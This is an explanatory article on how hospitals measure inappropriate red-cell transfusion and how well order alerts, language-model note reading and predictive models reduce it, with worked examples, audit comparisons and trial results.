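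κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each approved 78% of units at random would agree on 66% of them (0.78² + 0.22²). The kappa in Ontario was 0.96, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 99% of units. A high kappa means the reviewers applied the same standard, but that standard may still be too strict or too lax.

The best-known American estimate comes from *Determination of Unnecessary Blood Transfusion by Comprehensive 15-Hospital Record Review* (2022). Two medical directors examined about 100 patient encounters at each of 15 community hospitals and concluded that 45% of the patients who received red cells could likely have done without them. Paxton (2023) interviewed two of the coauthors, David Jadwin and Jonathan Waters. Jadwin said that kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, was 0.60 or higher. Waters said that Jadwin had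 looked for reviewers who advocated fewer transfusions, and that the average blood banker probably wouldn't have objected to many of the transfusions they judged unnecessary. Jadwin agreed that there was a bias but thought it was "in the right direction". He also runs a company that reviews charts for hospitals.

Unlike most auditors, the reviewers also looked for missed chances to avoid transfusion, such as treating anemia earlier. A woman who arrives for surgery with untreated iron deficiency may need blood two days later, and a reviewer could still call that transfusion avoidable. This is a fair criticism of the hospital, but it doesn't help the physician who has to decide on the second day whether to transfuse. Software that appears when the physician orders blood also comes too late to get the deficiency treated before surgery.

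### One hundred invented orders

Suppose the physicians at a hospital place 100 orders for red cells. Hemoglobin is below 7 g/dL for 40 of them, 7 to 8 for 35, and above 8 for 25. Chart reviewers find a good reason for 30 of the 60 orders at 7 or above. They reject 5 of the 40 orders below 7, perhaps because the patient had adapted to long-standing anemia and felt well. Overuse is then:

- by a cutoff of 7: (35 + 25) ÷ 100 = 60%
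- by a cutoff of 8: 25 ÷ 100 = 25%
- by chart review: (30 + 5) ÷ 100 = 35%

If the reviewers are right, the cutoff of 7 misclassifies 35 orders. It flags 30 justified orders and passes 5 unjustified ones. The cutoff of 8 comes closer to the chart-review total, but it may flag the wrong patients. It passes every order between 7 and 8, and some of the 25 orders above 8 may have been for patients who were bleeding.

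Hospitals can save work by having a computer pick out the orders for people to review. Hoeltge, Brown and colleagues, in *Computer-assisted audits of blood component transfusion*, screened the use of 15,873 units of red cells by computer. One of the nine hospitals in the survey by Metcalf and colleagues still selects cases by threshold before clinicians review them. In the example, such an audit with a cutoff of 7 would put overuse at 30%, because nobody would look at the 40 orders below the cutoff.

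### Why published rates run from 22% to over 90%

Mistry and colleagues state that clinicians transfuse at inappropriate hemoglobin values "22–93.5% of the time", citing three studies. The lower figure comes from *Inappropriate Packed RBC Transfusion in a Tertiary Care Center* (Sadeghi, Belali and colleagues, 2017), a study of 1,000 transfusions at a hospital in Tehran. Of these, 21.9% were inappropriate with a cutoff of 10 g/dL, and 50.1% with a cutoff of 8 g/dL.

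The upper figure comes from the Danish hospital. Norgaard and colleagues found that physicians started only 6.5% of transfusions at a hemoglobin level of 7.3 g/dL or lower, as the national guideline recommended. The other 93.5% started above that level, but only 27% of all transfusions started at 9.3 g/dL or higher, where transfusion is "not recommended". Most of the 93.5% were between the two levels, where the right decision depends on the patient.

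The third study, *Adherence to blood product transfusion guidelines* (Sadana, Kummangal and colleagues, 2021), covers 3,140 units in an American intensive care unit. Patients received 30% of the units at a hemoglobin of 7 g/dL or above. After Sadana and colleagues excluded patients with coronary disease, low blood pressure, a fast pulse or drugs to support blood pressure, 12.3% remained. By that definition of overuse, the published range would start well below 22%.

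In data from Northern Ireland, the share of transfusions judged inappropriate varies widely with the hemoglobin cutoff. Barr and colleagues used four thresholds: 7 g/dL for patients under 65 without cardiovascular or cerebrovascular disease, 8 for older patients without either disease, 9 for patients with either, and 10 for those with significant bleeding or recent cancer treatment. By these criteria, 23% of transfusions were inappropriate. If one cutoff is applied to all patients, their counts give 80% at 7 g/dL, 48% at 8, 18% at 9 and 5% at 10.

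Criteria can be strict in other ways. At the Polish hospital, a hemoglobin between 6 and 7 g/dL justified a transfusion only if the patient also had symptoms or laboratory signs of oxygen shortage. Czempik and colleagues also rejected any second unit that physicians gave without reassessing the patient. Of the 612 units they judged inappropriate, 179 were rejected because the patient had no symptoms and 260 because they were second units given without a new hemoglobin measurement. If the criteria had accepted all of these units, the rate of inappropriate transfusion would have been 21% instead of 74%. *Where Do We Stand in Blood Transfusion Practices*, an audit in Pakistan, found a similar rate, 73.6%, in a very different group of patients, 42% of whom were in gynecology and obstetrics.

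*Audit of Blood Component Utilization and Request Appropriateness* (Jain, Gosai and Shukla, 2026) reviewed every eligible request for blood at an Indian teaching hospital from July to December 2025, including 4,218 requests for red cells. This large audit used more lenient criteria, accepting any red-cell request at a hemoglobin of 8 g/dL or below. Above 8, it required a record of symptoms, a fast pulse, low blood pressure or expected surgical blood loss. It found that 28.7% of red-cell requests did not meet these criteria. This share is higher than expected, because hemoglobin averaged 6.8 g/dL with a standard deviation of 1.4. If the values followed a bell curve, only about 20% of requests would have been above 8. The distribution may be skewed, or the reviewers may have rejected some requests because of missing paperwork.

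Suppose the 72-year-old woman with the new hip has no cardiovascular disease, bleeding or symptoms, and her physician orders one unit when her hemoglobin is 7.6 g/dL.

| Audit | Criterion that applies to her | Verdict on her transfusion | Overall share outside criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and colleagues | Below 8 g/dL (restrictive version) | Justified | 50.1% |
| Norgaard and colleagues | 7.3 g/dL or lower | Outside the guideline | 93.5% |
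| Barr and colleagues | Below 8 g/dL at age 65 or over | Justified | 23% |
| Czempik and colleagues | Below 7 g/dL with symptoms, or below 6 | Inappropriate | 73.9% |
| Jain and colleagues | 8 g/dL or lower | Justified | 28.7% |

Rates of inappropriate transfusion also change when guidelines change. In *An audit of platelet transfusions at a tertiary care center*, Yakymi and Cohn (2026) judged the same platelet transfusions by their hospital's old criteria and by a new international guideline. Of 23 transfusions for lumbar puncture, 5 were inappropriate by the old criteria and 14 by the new guideline. For red cells after a heart attack, the rate could fall, since AABB now recommends the liberal strategy.

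### Comparing hospitals with different patients

A trauma center will use more blood than a hospital for elective eye surgery, however careful its physicians are. To allow for such differences in case mix, analysts can calculate how many transfusions a hospital would have if each type of patient received blood at a reference rate:

expected transfusions = sum over patient groups of (patients in the group × reference rate)

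Suppose the reference rates are 40% for heart surgery patients and 5% for general medical patients. The expected number of transfused patients at a hospital with 200 heart surgery patients and 800 medical patients is then 120. If the hospital transfuses 132, its ratio of observed to expected is 1.1. A hospital with 1,000 medical patients that transfuses 75 has a ratio of 1.5, although it transfuses far fewer people. Because the reference rates usually reflect average practice, every hospital can have a ratio near 1 even if all of them transfuse too much.

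Unadjusted rankings of departments are easy to misread. In the Indian audit, 82% of requests from oncology met the criteria, compared with 64% from obstetrics and gynecology. These figures combine red cells, platelets and plasma, and plasma requests met the criteria least often. Jain and colleagues warn that a department's rank may partly reflect which products it orders.

Differences in transfusion rates, even after adjustment, do not show which rate is appropriate. *Geographic variation in blood transfusion* (2026) found that the adjusted odds of transfusion for bleeding after childbirth were 67% lower in the US Midwest than in the Northeast, which could mean overuse in the Northeast or underuse in the Midwest. Waters told Paxton that some orthopedic surgeons in his hospital system transfused 88% of their joint-replacement patients and others transfused none. When his team looked into hip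 replacements, they found that surgeons used different hemoglobin triggers and different incisions, and the team could not fully separate the effects of the two.

Another approach is to restrict an audit to similar patients. *A retrospective observational analysis of red blood cell transfusion practices* was designed to include only stable, non-bleeding patients from nine intensive care units. It excluded anyone whose hemoglobin had fallen by 3 g/dL in the 12 hours before a transfusion, or who received another transfusion in the 12 hours after, since both suggest bleeding. But the second exclusion would also remove stable patients who needlessly received a second unit within 12 hours, because the audit would count them as bleeding.

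### Missing patients, missing reasons and convenient labels

All the measures so far start from orders that physicians placed. As Mistry and colleagues note, their data do not capture the physician who correctly decides against a transfusion. Nor do such data capture the one who wrongly decides against it. SHOT included under-transfusion and delay that worsened a patient's outcome in its 2009 definition of inappropriate transfusion, but measuring them requires a different denominator:

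underuse = patients who needed blood and did not get it ÷ all patients who needed blood

To find patients who should have received blood but didn't, auditors have to search the records of everyone with a low hemoglobin. Raza, Risk and colleagues (2025) did something close to this for general medical patients. Among patients with heart disease and a hemoglobin of 6.0 to 6.9 g/dL, the probability of transfusion was 76% at teaching hospitals and 81% at others. Roughly a fifth to a quarter went without blood, although almost every guideline would support transfusion at that level. Some may have declined it or been close to death, so auditors would need to read the charts to determine how many were undertreated. For patients with sickle cell disease, many of whom live with a low hemoglobin for years, the probabilities were only 12% and 29%.

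Chart review also depends on what someone wrote down. *Red Blood Cell Transfusion in the Emergency Department* found no reason for the transfusion in the charts of 39% of 529 patients. An auditor can count such cases as overuse, count them as appropriate or set them aside, and this choice could change the overuse rate by up to 39 percentage points. Jain and colleagues counted missing evidence as a failure to meet the criteria. Yakymi and Cohn placed about 9% of adult platelet orders in a separate "indeterminate" category. *Use of platelets and the challenge of adherence to guidelines* (Addams, Stanworth and Metcalf, 2026) describes a Canadian audit whose investigators gave physicians the benefit of the doubt by applying the more permissive threshold for procedures to the whole admission when the time of a procedure was missing. Missing documentation also affects models that learn from recorded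 practice.

Once a measure has consequences for physicians, they can also meet it without changing how they transfuse. Jadwin told Paxton that some physicians tick "bleeding" on the order form whenever hemoglobin is not below 7, even if the bleeding is marginal or nonexistent. A physician can also meet a single-unit target by placing two single-unit orders in a row. Measures based only on laboratory values are less vulnerable to false reasons, but they also leave out true ones. A sensible compromise is to accept the stated reason for routine reporting and check a random sample of orders against patients' charts.

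### When a fall in use is an improvement

A hospital can reduce its overuse rate and still treat patients worse. In the invented example, chart review found 65 justified orders and 35 unjustified ones. Suppose another 10 patients needed blood but never got an order, so underuse is 13% (10 of the 75 patients who needed blood). The hospital then discourages transfusion, and physicians drop 15 unjustified orders and 10 justified ones. Overuse falls from 35% to 27% (20 of the remaining 75 orders), but underuse doubles to 27% (20 of the 75 patients). A report based only on orders would miss the rise in underuse.

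Before calling a drop in transfusions an improvement, a hospital should check what share of severely anemic patients received no blood and how long urgent transfusions were delayed. It should also show that deaths, heart attacks, strokes and readmissions did not increase. For patients with brain injuries, it should also check recovery of function. Addams and colleagues call for quality improvement studies to report outcomes such as mortality and bleeding alongside transfusion numbers. Alert studies that report fewer transfusions often lack this evidence. *Red Blood Cell Transfusion Alerts*, by Prochaska and Czako, found that fewer studies examined mortality, readmissions, length of stay or costs.

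The hospital must follow all patients with anemia, including those it did not transfuse. If physicians stop transfusing mildly ill patients, the remaining transfused patients will be sicker on average, and their death rate will rise even if nobody is worse off. A register of transfusions will also omit deaths among patients who should have received blood but did not.

Even if it studies the right patients, one hospital may have too few to detect harm. It would need about 13,500 anemic patients before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in 30-day mortality from 9% to 10%. For most hospitals, finding "no significant increase in deaths" is therefore weak reassurance, and they would have to pool their data with others to learn more.

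## Alerts that check a transfusion order against a guideline

An alert compares a patient's hemoglobin with a cutoff, as an auditor does, but while the physician is still placing the order. *Improving Blood Transfusion Practices in a Community Hospital Setting* (Sardar, Azharuddin and colleagues, 2018) traces these alerts to a system that the Latter Day Saints Hospital in Utah installed in 1987. Between 1988 and 1992, the average hematocrit (the percentage of blood volume that consists of red cells) at transfusion there fell from 27.65 to 25.83. Many hospitals have since reported that their physicians transfused less after they introduced an alert, but far fewer have run a trial that could show whether the alert caused the reduction.

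### From order to override

Stanford's hospital switched on its alert in 2010, and other hospitals later copied it. *Why Providers Transfuse Blood Products Outside Recommended Guidelines* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. When a clinician orders red cells, the software looks up the patient's last recorded hemoglobin. It then searches the problem list, a list of current diagnoses that clinicians maintain by hand, for acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina) or acute hemorrhage. If the order falls outside the guideline, a message interrupts the clinician and shows the guideline and the patient's three most recent hemoglobin values. The clinician can then cancel the order, or give a reason and proceed.

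```
when a clinician orders red cells:
    hb = last recorded hemoglobin, in g/dL
    exempt = problem list contains acute coronary syndrome
             or acute hemorrhage
    if hb > 8, or (hb > 7 and not exempt):
        show guideline and last three hemoglobin values
        clinician cancels the order, or gives a reason and proceeds
    otherwise:
        the order proceeds
```

The 72-year-old woman with the new hip has a hemoglobin of 7.6 g/dL and neither diagnosis, so an order for her would trigger the alert. The preset reasons include acute bleeding, acute coronary syndrome with hemoglobin below 8, and recent heart or chest surgery with hemoglobin below 8. None of these applies to her. Her physician would have to cancel the order or choose "other", and could type a comment.

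The exemption applies only when hemoglobin is between 7 and 8 g/dL. An order for a patient with acute hemorrhage on the problem list and a hemoglobin of 8.3 still triggers the alert, even though hemoglobin can look reassuring early in a bleed. The exemption also fails if nobody has added the bleeding to the list. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the alerts that fired for bleeding patients to inconsistent use of problem lists.

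*Effectiveness of Provider Education Followed by Computerized Provider Order Entry Alerts* (Patel, Rains and Clark, 2016) describes an alert at the University of Tennessee Medical Center that depends on the reason the physician selects on the order form. Choosing "active bleeding" or "acute cardiovascular insufficiency" turns the alert off. For patients with cancer or kidney failure, it fires when hemoglobin is above 10 g/dL for any order and above 8 for an order of two or more units. For everyone else, it fires above 7 for any order and between 6 and 7 for two or more units. The alert doesn't rely on a problem list that may be outdated, but a physician can silence it by selecting a reason that doesn't apply to the patient. Staff therefore reviewed the records behind "active bleeding" orders and emailed physicians whose reason didn't seem to fit.

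### Transfusion before and after an alert

Stanford began with a hospital-wide education campaign, which lowered the share of transfusions ordered at a hemoglobin above 8 g/dL from 57% to 52%. After Stanford introduced the alert, the share fell below 30%. Yet clinicians went ahead with the transfusion after 10,442 (98%) of the 10,642 alerts that Chen and colleagues analyzed.

So few cancellations cannot explain the drop. Suppose physicians place 100 orders, 52 of them for patients with hemoglobin above 8 g/dL. If the other 48 orders stay the same, the 52 have to fall to about 20 for their share of all orders to reach 30%. Canceling 2% of them would remove about one. Chen and colleagues infer that the alert taught clinicians indirectly, so that after a few interruptions they stopped placing such orders. That is plausible, but anything else that discouraged transfusion at Stanford in those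 years could have produced the same drop. Blood use in the United States as a whole began to fall in 2010, the year the alert started.

*Restrictive blood transfusion practices are associated with improved patient outcomes* (2014) compares Stanford inpatients discharged between 2008 and 2013, before and after the alert. The average number of units per transfused patient fell from 3.6 to 2.7, and the cost of buying red cells fell from $283,130 per 1,000 discharges in 2009 to $205,050 in 2013. Mortality among transfused patients dropped by 40%, and their average stay shortened from 10.1 to 6.2 days.

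These improvements are too large to credit to the alert. In the trials that Cochrane pooled, restrictive strategies left mortality almost unchanged. If the alert had mainly discouraged transfusion in milder cases, mortality among transfused patients should also have risen. A change in the mix of patients or in other aspects of their care over the six years is a more likely explanation. The figures are some reassurance that mortality across the hospital did not rise as transfusion fell.

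A more careful method is the interrupted time series, which uses many monthly measurements instead of one average before and one after. Analysts fit a line with a possible jump and a possible bend at the time of the change:

share in month t = a + b × t + c × (0 before the change, 1 after) + d × (months since the change)

Here b is the trend before the alert, c is the immediate jump and d is the change in the trend. A steady decline in blood use, such as a national one, shows up in b, so the analysts don't mistake it for an effect of the alert.

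Atia, Evison and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of clinical decision support*, applied this method to 96,769 red-cell prescriptions at a large teaching hospital in Birmingham, England, from January 2010 to August 2019. The hospital introduced a warning at 10 g/dL in May 2012. It added a warning at 8 g/dL (7 in critical care) in May 2015, and applied the cutoff of 7 everywhere in July 2016. Prescribers had to type their password to proceed past a warning.

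The results differed by specialty. Outside critical care, hematology and oncology, the first two warnings had no significant effect. After the third, the share of transfusions given at 7 g/dL or above dropped by about 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 11.5). Over the whole period, the share fell from 65% to 55%. In critical care, it dropped by 5 points after the 2015 warning, but the monthly trend then shifted upward by 0.26 points. At that rate, the benefit relative to the earlier trend would disappear in about 20 months. Critical care staff repeatedly asked the hospital to remove the warnings, saying they added to alert fatigue (no longer paying attention because alerts are frequent) and did nothing for patients.

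In hematology and oncology, the share was not significantly lower by the end of the study. These physicians had a good reason to ignore the warning. Until 2019, the hospital's own guideline set a hemoglobin threshold of 8 g/dL for patients undergoing intensive treatment for blood cancers, so for three years the software flagged prescriptions at 7.5 g/dL that followed the guideline.

An interrupted time series cannot separate an alert's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. Atia and colleagues note that the Birmingham hospital appointed its first dedicated transfusion consultant in 2015 and then trained staff more intensively. Patient blood management, an approach that treats anemia early and reserves transfusion for patients who need it, also spread during those years. Each change to the warnings also came with education for users.

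Monmouth Medical Center, a community teaching hospital in New Jersey, adopted an alert modeled on Stanford's in November 2016. Red-cell use fell from 313.5 to 293.2 units a month, a 6.5% drop that was not statistically significant. Sardar and colleagues had only three months of data after the change, so they could easily have missed a real effect. The hospital had already reduced its use from 410 units a month in 2009 through new guidelines and other efforts, which may have left fewer unnecessary transfusions for an alert to prevent. One of those efforts required a pathology resident to approve orders outside the guideline, but the hospital soon dropped this requirement because it delayed transfusions.

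### How much education can do alone

The Tennessee hospital separated education from alerts by starting them a year apart. In April 2015 it began giving physicians lectures, pocket cards and data on their own ordering, and staff emailed those whose orders fell outside the guideline. The alerts followed in April 2016, but a programming flaw affected them until June.

| Measure at the Tennessee hospital | 2014 | After a year of education | After four months of corrected alerts |
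|---|---|---|---|
| Orders with hemoglobin above 8 g/dL before transfusion | 16.6% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Orders with hemoglobin above 10 g/dL after transfusion | 14.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Non-emergency orders for two units | 45.3% | 22.7% | 16.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came after the education and before the alerts, and the further drop in two-unit orders was not significant. If the hospital had introduced both in the same month, a before-and-after study could have attributed the whole change to the alerts. Still, of the 174 alerts that fired in four months, 119 led clinicians to reduce a two-unit order to one unit and 14 led them to cancel it. Of the 119 patients whose orders were reduced, 84 received no more red cells in the next 48 hours. Patel and colleagues count 98 units saved, a small number for a hospital that handles about 500 red-cell orders a month.

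Results at other hospitals vary. Patel and colleagues cite one hospital where red-cell use fell from 60.8 to 44.2 units per 1,000 patient-days with alerts alone, and another where alerts had no effect beyond that of an education program. In Cleveland, University Hospitals (2026) announced that its transfusions had fallen by about 40% since 2017 with the help of software that analyzes past transfusions. The announcement promotes the software, so its explanation for the drop deserves some caution. But the hospital system added real-time alerts from the same supplier only in 2026. Since transfusions can fall that far before such alerts are added, a drop after a hospital introduces alerts is weak evidence that the alerts caused it.

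### Randomized comparisons

In a randomized trial, clinicians with and without an alert work through the same years and hear the same lectures. The University of Colorado Hospital ran such a trial from April 2021 to April 2022, at first with 1,640 clinicians. Mistry and colleagues describe its three arms:

- **Better order form.** The form preselected one unit and no longer had buttons for ordering several. Above 6.9 g/dL, clinicians had to choose an accepted reason for transfusion.
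- **Better form plus in-line text.** The form also showed the guideline when hemoglobin was above 6.9, but clinicians did not have to respond.
- **Better form plus interruptive alert.** A pop-up appeared above 6.9, and clinicians had to remove the order or select a reason to continue.

The main comparison was between the first arm and the other two combined. The investigators considered extending the trial to 18 months, but stopped at 12 because an interim analysis "suggested very strongly" that there was no significant difference between the arms. They had published no full results by early December 2026.

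This outcome suggests that interrupting physicians adds little to a well-designed form. The trial did not test whether an alert is better than the old form, because every arm received the new one. It could also have missed a small benefit. In the investigators' simulations, a year-long trial had only a 64% chance of detecting a 10% relative reduction in orders outside the guideline. Clinicians in different arms also worked in the same hospital, so those who saw alerts may have influenced their colleagues in other arms, which would have reduced the difference between the arms.

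A University of Utah trial compared an alert with no alert. ClinicalTrials.Veeva and BiotechHunter both reproduce its registry entry, *Clinical Decision Support for Blood Transfusions to Improve Guideline Adherence*, which lists 1,543 ordering clinicians and dates of February 2023 to February 2024. Clinicians select a reason for each order. If the patient's laboratory values do not fit that reason, one group sees the alert and the other does not. The trial covered red cells, plasma, platelets and cryoprecipitate (a plasma product rich in clotting factors). Its design addresses the question facing hospitals without an alert more directly than Colorado's does, but the investigators had not published results by early December 2026 either.

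Stanford researchers tested a platelet alert by randomizing 446 patient charts to show or hide it. Over nine months, physicians gave 25% fewer platelets that met the alert's criteria when the alert was visible, an average of 49.1 a month compared with 65.7 when it was hidden (P = 0.07). Much of that gap came from differences in how long the patients were in the hospital. After the researchers adjusted for this, the rates were 2.1 and 2.4, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.53).

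Randomizing by chart is a poor way to detect the teaching effect that Chen and colleagues proposed, because the same physician may see the alert for one patient and not for the next. If the alert teaches her to order fewer platelets, she will order fewer for both patients, and the two groups will look alike. In Colorado and Utah, assigning each clinician to one version reduced this problem. The randomized evidence is not uniformly negative, since Atia and colleagues cite a 2007 randomized trial that found decision support effective for all blood components.

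### Why clinicians proceed

Override rates vary widely. Clinicians overrode 98% of the alerts at Stanford and 86% at Monmouth. At the Medical University of South Carolina, they overrode 71% and canceled the order after 16%, according to a report in The Hospitalist from AABB's 2019 meeting. The South Carolina alert fires when hemoglobin is above 7 g/dL or hasn't been recorded in the past 24 hours, but it skips patients who are in surgery or have sickle cell disease. Skipping orders that physicians would almost certainly defend lowers the override rate. In Tennessee, clinicians kept a two-unit order after only 22% of alerts, perhaps because they could reduce the order instead of canceling it.

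The override rate can also be high when an alert is working. Suppose physicians place 100 orders a month above the cutoff, 60 with a good reason and 40 without. If the alert leads them to stop placing the 40, it will fire 60 times a month and physicians will override it every time, even though orders above the cutoff have fallen by 40%. But few hospitals are likely to stop every unjustified order. At Monmouth, reviewers examined the charts of 100 transfusions that went ahead after an alert and found 48 of them unjustified.

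At Stanford, clinicians chose "acute bleeding" for 34% of the alerts and "other" for more than half. Most of those who chose "other" typed nothing, so about a third of all alerts have no recorded reason. Two physicians sorted the 2,216 available comments into categories. Up to 26% of comments cited the protocol of a specialty service, such as the stem cell transplant service, which transfused below 8 g/dL. Another 10 to 15% mentioned an upcoming operation or procedure, 11 to 12% mentioned symptoms, and 2 to 5% said the patient was about to go home. Some clinicians typed only a value such as 7.2, apparently because they considered it close enough to 7.

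Chen and colleagues regard transfusion before a procedure or discharge as questionable. Studies have found no benefit from transfusing before surgery rather than in response to blood loss. In South Carolina, the most common reason for overriding an alert was preparation for an invasive procedure, at 32% of overrides, compared with 23% for active bleeding. At Monmouth, the largest group of unjustified transfusions (29%) went to patients without symptoms before or during surgery. This habit would be a good target for education because it recurs across hospitals and software can often detect that a patient has an operation scheduled.

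Many of the people who see an alert did not make the decision to transfuse. At Stanford, residents (physicians in training) gave 55% of the responses. About a quarter of the alerts appeared to nurses, who were entering orders for physicians or following a protocol. A nurse who has just received a spoken order is in a weak position to cancel it. In South Carolina, overrides dropped sharply in July, when new residents started, and changes to orders rose by the same amount. New residents may be more open to advice, but they also have less experience judging when it is wrong.

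The South Carolina team found no increase in overrides over ten months, which is some evidence against alert fatigue, at least at about 195 alerts a month. In Birmingham, the effect faded in critical care, where prescribers often saw the warning.

Nobody can tell from an override rate alone how many transfusions were mistakes. Lisa Shieh, who coauthored the Stanford study, said in MDedge's *Why physicians override best practice alerts*, "We can't say that all of these orders are inappropriate."

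### One cutoff for different patients

Some overrides are predictable because the rule is too crude. Prochaska and Czako, at the University of Chicago, reviewed 32 published tools for red-cell orders and found that 56% used hemoglobin or hematocrit alone as the trigger, without accounting for other illnesses or the clinical situation. *Clinical decision support reduces overuse*, for example, describes an alert at an Oregon hospital that appeared whenever the latest hematocrit was 21% or higher, roughly a hemoglobin of 7 g/dL. Only half of the publications in the review specified which patients the tool was for.

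Half of the tools followed the hospital's own policy, and 13% came with no justification. The reviewers counted 12 publications that cited a guideline or trial in one summary and 28 in another. By either count, only one tool fully matched the evidence it cited.

The next table applies four of the rules to one-unit orders for three patients.

| Hospital | New hip, 7.6 g/dL, no symptoms | Heart attack, 8.8 g/dL | Bleeding ulcer, 7.4 g/dL |
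|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Alert | Alert | No alert if hemorrhage is on the problem list |
| Monmouth | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Birmingham, from July 2016 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Tennessee | Alert | No alert if the physician selects acute cardiovascular insufficiency | No alert if the physician selects active bleeding |

All four rules flag the order for the woman with the new hip, although AABB's threshold for orthopedic surgery is 8 g/dL. The alert does little harm in her case because the trials offer no evidence that a transfusion would help her.

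The alert is a bigger problem for the patient with the heart attack, because it challenges an order that follows AABB's conditional 2025 advice to transfuse such patients when hemoglobin is below 10 g/dL. Stanford's published rule exempts acute coronary syndrome only up to 8 g/dL, and the matching reason on the override list has the same limit.

Raising that limit to 10 would overcorrect, because acute coronary syndrome includes unstable angina and AABB's recommendation covers only heart attacks. The software would also have to distinguish a new heart attack from an old one, since the threshold for existing cardiovascular disease is still 8. Tennessee turned the alert off for acute cardiovascular insufficiency at a time when AABB made no recommendation for acute coronary syndrome. Its system therefore doesn't conflict with the newer recommendation, but it leaves the physician without advice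 in a case where guidance now exists. Because these alerts respond only to orders, none of them would prompt a physician who hadn't considered transfusing a heart attack patient with a hemoglobin of 8.8.

Guidelines will keep changing, so alerts will need updates. The Tennessee alerts went live in April 2016 using AABB's 2012 guideline, and AABB published a new one that October. Only 31% of the publications in the Chicago review described a plan for updating the tool. Without one, an alert can keep using an old threshold for years after the evidence has changed.

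### Language models and the missing context

Much of the context these rules lack is in free-text notes. A nurse may have written that the patient passed black stools overnight, a sign of bleeding, or a physician may have noted that the patient had chest pain while walking to the bathroom. When a physician orders a transfusion, a language model could read the notes and report any bleeding, symptoms or recent heart attack it finds. A conventional rule could then apply the right threshold. If the software also displayed the sentence it relied on, the physician could check the finding.

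Stanford's override comments show why simpler text processing falls short. Chen and colleagues first sorted the comments by keyword, which assigned a category to 95% of them. When a physician checked the results, 26% needed correction, even though most comments were probably only a few words long. Hospital notes are harder to process because "no active bleeding" contains the words "active bleeding", and clinicians often copy yesterday's findings into today's note. A model cannot recover information that nobody recorded, and if it misreads a note, it could suppress a useful alert or supply a false reason for transfusion.

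*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026) tested ICUGuardian, a group of language-model agents that reviews an intensive-care patient's record every hour, consults clinical guidelines and warns staff of emerging problems. The researchers replayed the records of 100 past stays and checked whether ICUGuardian anticipated four kinds of treatment: drugs to raise blood pressure, mechanical ventilation, continuous kidney replacement therapy and blood products. It anticipated 48 of the 61 times that physicians started one of these treatments, compared with 38 for the best general-purpose language model working alone with similar tools. It also issued fewer alerts than any of the general-purpose models, but 195 of its 271 treatment alerts matched no eligible treatment start.

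The study does not show that ICUGuardian can judge a transfusion order. Blood products were one of four treatments, and the category included plasma. The system was scored against what physicians had done, so predicting an unnecessary transfusion that they gave would count as correct. Three intensive-care physicians separately rated the timing of 46 alerts and found it appropriate in 83% of their assessments. But the researchers had paired each alert with a treatment the patient received, so the ratings provide little information about alerts for treatments that patients did not need.

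ICUGuardian also had no access to clinical notes, because the researchers removed free text to keep hints about later events out of the record. In one case it detected that a patient's blood was not clotting properly but did not predict a plasma transfusion, citing the lack of documented active bleeding. A note might have mentioned bleeding, but the researchers could not test whether the system would have picked up the mention.

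A direct test could use charts like the 100 from Monmouth, where reviewers judged 52 transfusions justified and 48 unjustified. The model would read only what was in each record when the physician placed the order. Researchers would then count how many justified and how many unjustified transfusions it let through without an alert.

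## Models that predict who will be transfused

Unlike alerts, which apply rules that people wrote, a predictive model derives its rule from the records of past patients and can use dozens of measurements at once. It estimates the probability that a patient will receive blood. Because it is fitted to past transfusion decisions, it is only as good a guide to treatment as those decisions were.

### From patient records to a recommendation

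Developers first decide which patients the model is for and when it will make its prediction. A hospital might want to know at 7 a.m. each day which orthopedic patients will receive red cells within 24 hours. Every past patient then supplies one row of data per morning. For someone like the 72-year-old woman with the new hip, a row could look like this:

| Hemoglobin (g/dL) | Change since yesterday | Pulse | Surgery in past 3 days | Red cells in next 24 hours |
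|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | −1.5 | 92 | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the label, the outcome the model learns to predict. The other columns are the inputs, and they may contain only information that was in the record at 7 a.m.

The choice of patients affects the probabilities a model gives. Glance, Nielson and Bonnema (2026), in *Evaluating Postpartum Hemorrhage Transfusion Risk With a Machine Learning Model*, built a model to help women in Ohio discuss the risk of transfusion before giving birth. In their health system, 2 to 2.7% of mothers received blood, but in their test data the share was about 64%, judging by the accuracy figures they report. Such a model may still rank women correctly by risk, but its probabilities will be far too high for a typical mother unless someone corrects for the sampling.

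Many inputs will be missing because physicians order tests selectively. Lactate, for example, is often missing because nobody was worried enough about the patient to measure it. Developers can drop patients with missing results, fill the gaps with the median, or estimate the values from the patient's other results. They can also add a column that marks a result as missing, which lets the model use the absence of a test as a predictor, though that absence reflects the physician's opinion of the patient.

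Fitting a model means finding the weights that bring its probabilities closest to the labels. Logistic regression, the simplest common method, adds up weighted inputs. With invented weights, it might give:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 13 − 1.6 × hemoglobin + 0.55 × (1 after recent surgery, otherwise 0)

For a hemoglobin of 7.6 g/dL after recent surgery, the right side is 1.39 and the probability p is 80%. At the previous day's hemoglobin of 9.1, p was 27%. Other methods use decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions such as whether hemoglobin is below 8. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the remaining errors.

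To turn a probability into a recommendation, someone has to set a threshold for acting on it. A standard formula weighs two kinds of error:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If failing to prepare blood for a patient who will receive it is four times as bad as preparing a unit that nobody uses, the threshold for preparing blood is a 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, probability of transfusion. The formula can't use that probability to set a threshold for giving blood, because that decision depends on whether the patient is likely to benefit, and the label does not record benefit.

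### Inputs that give the decision away

Leakage occurs when the inputs include information that would not be available at the time of prediction. Glance and colleagues at first left in the inputs the number of units each mother received, and their best model had an AUROC of 0.97. After they removed that number, the AUROC fell to 0.71.

Most leaks are harder to spot. Hospitals often finalize diagnosis codes only after discharge, but the database stores them alongside results from the first day. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review of 92 studies that used MIMIC, a public database of hospital records, to predict events during the same admission. Of these, 37 had used such codes. A model predicting on Monday whether a patient will be transfused could be using a code for "acute blood loss anemia" that was added because the patient bled on Thursday.

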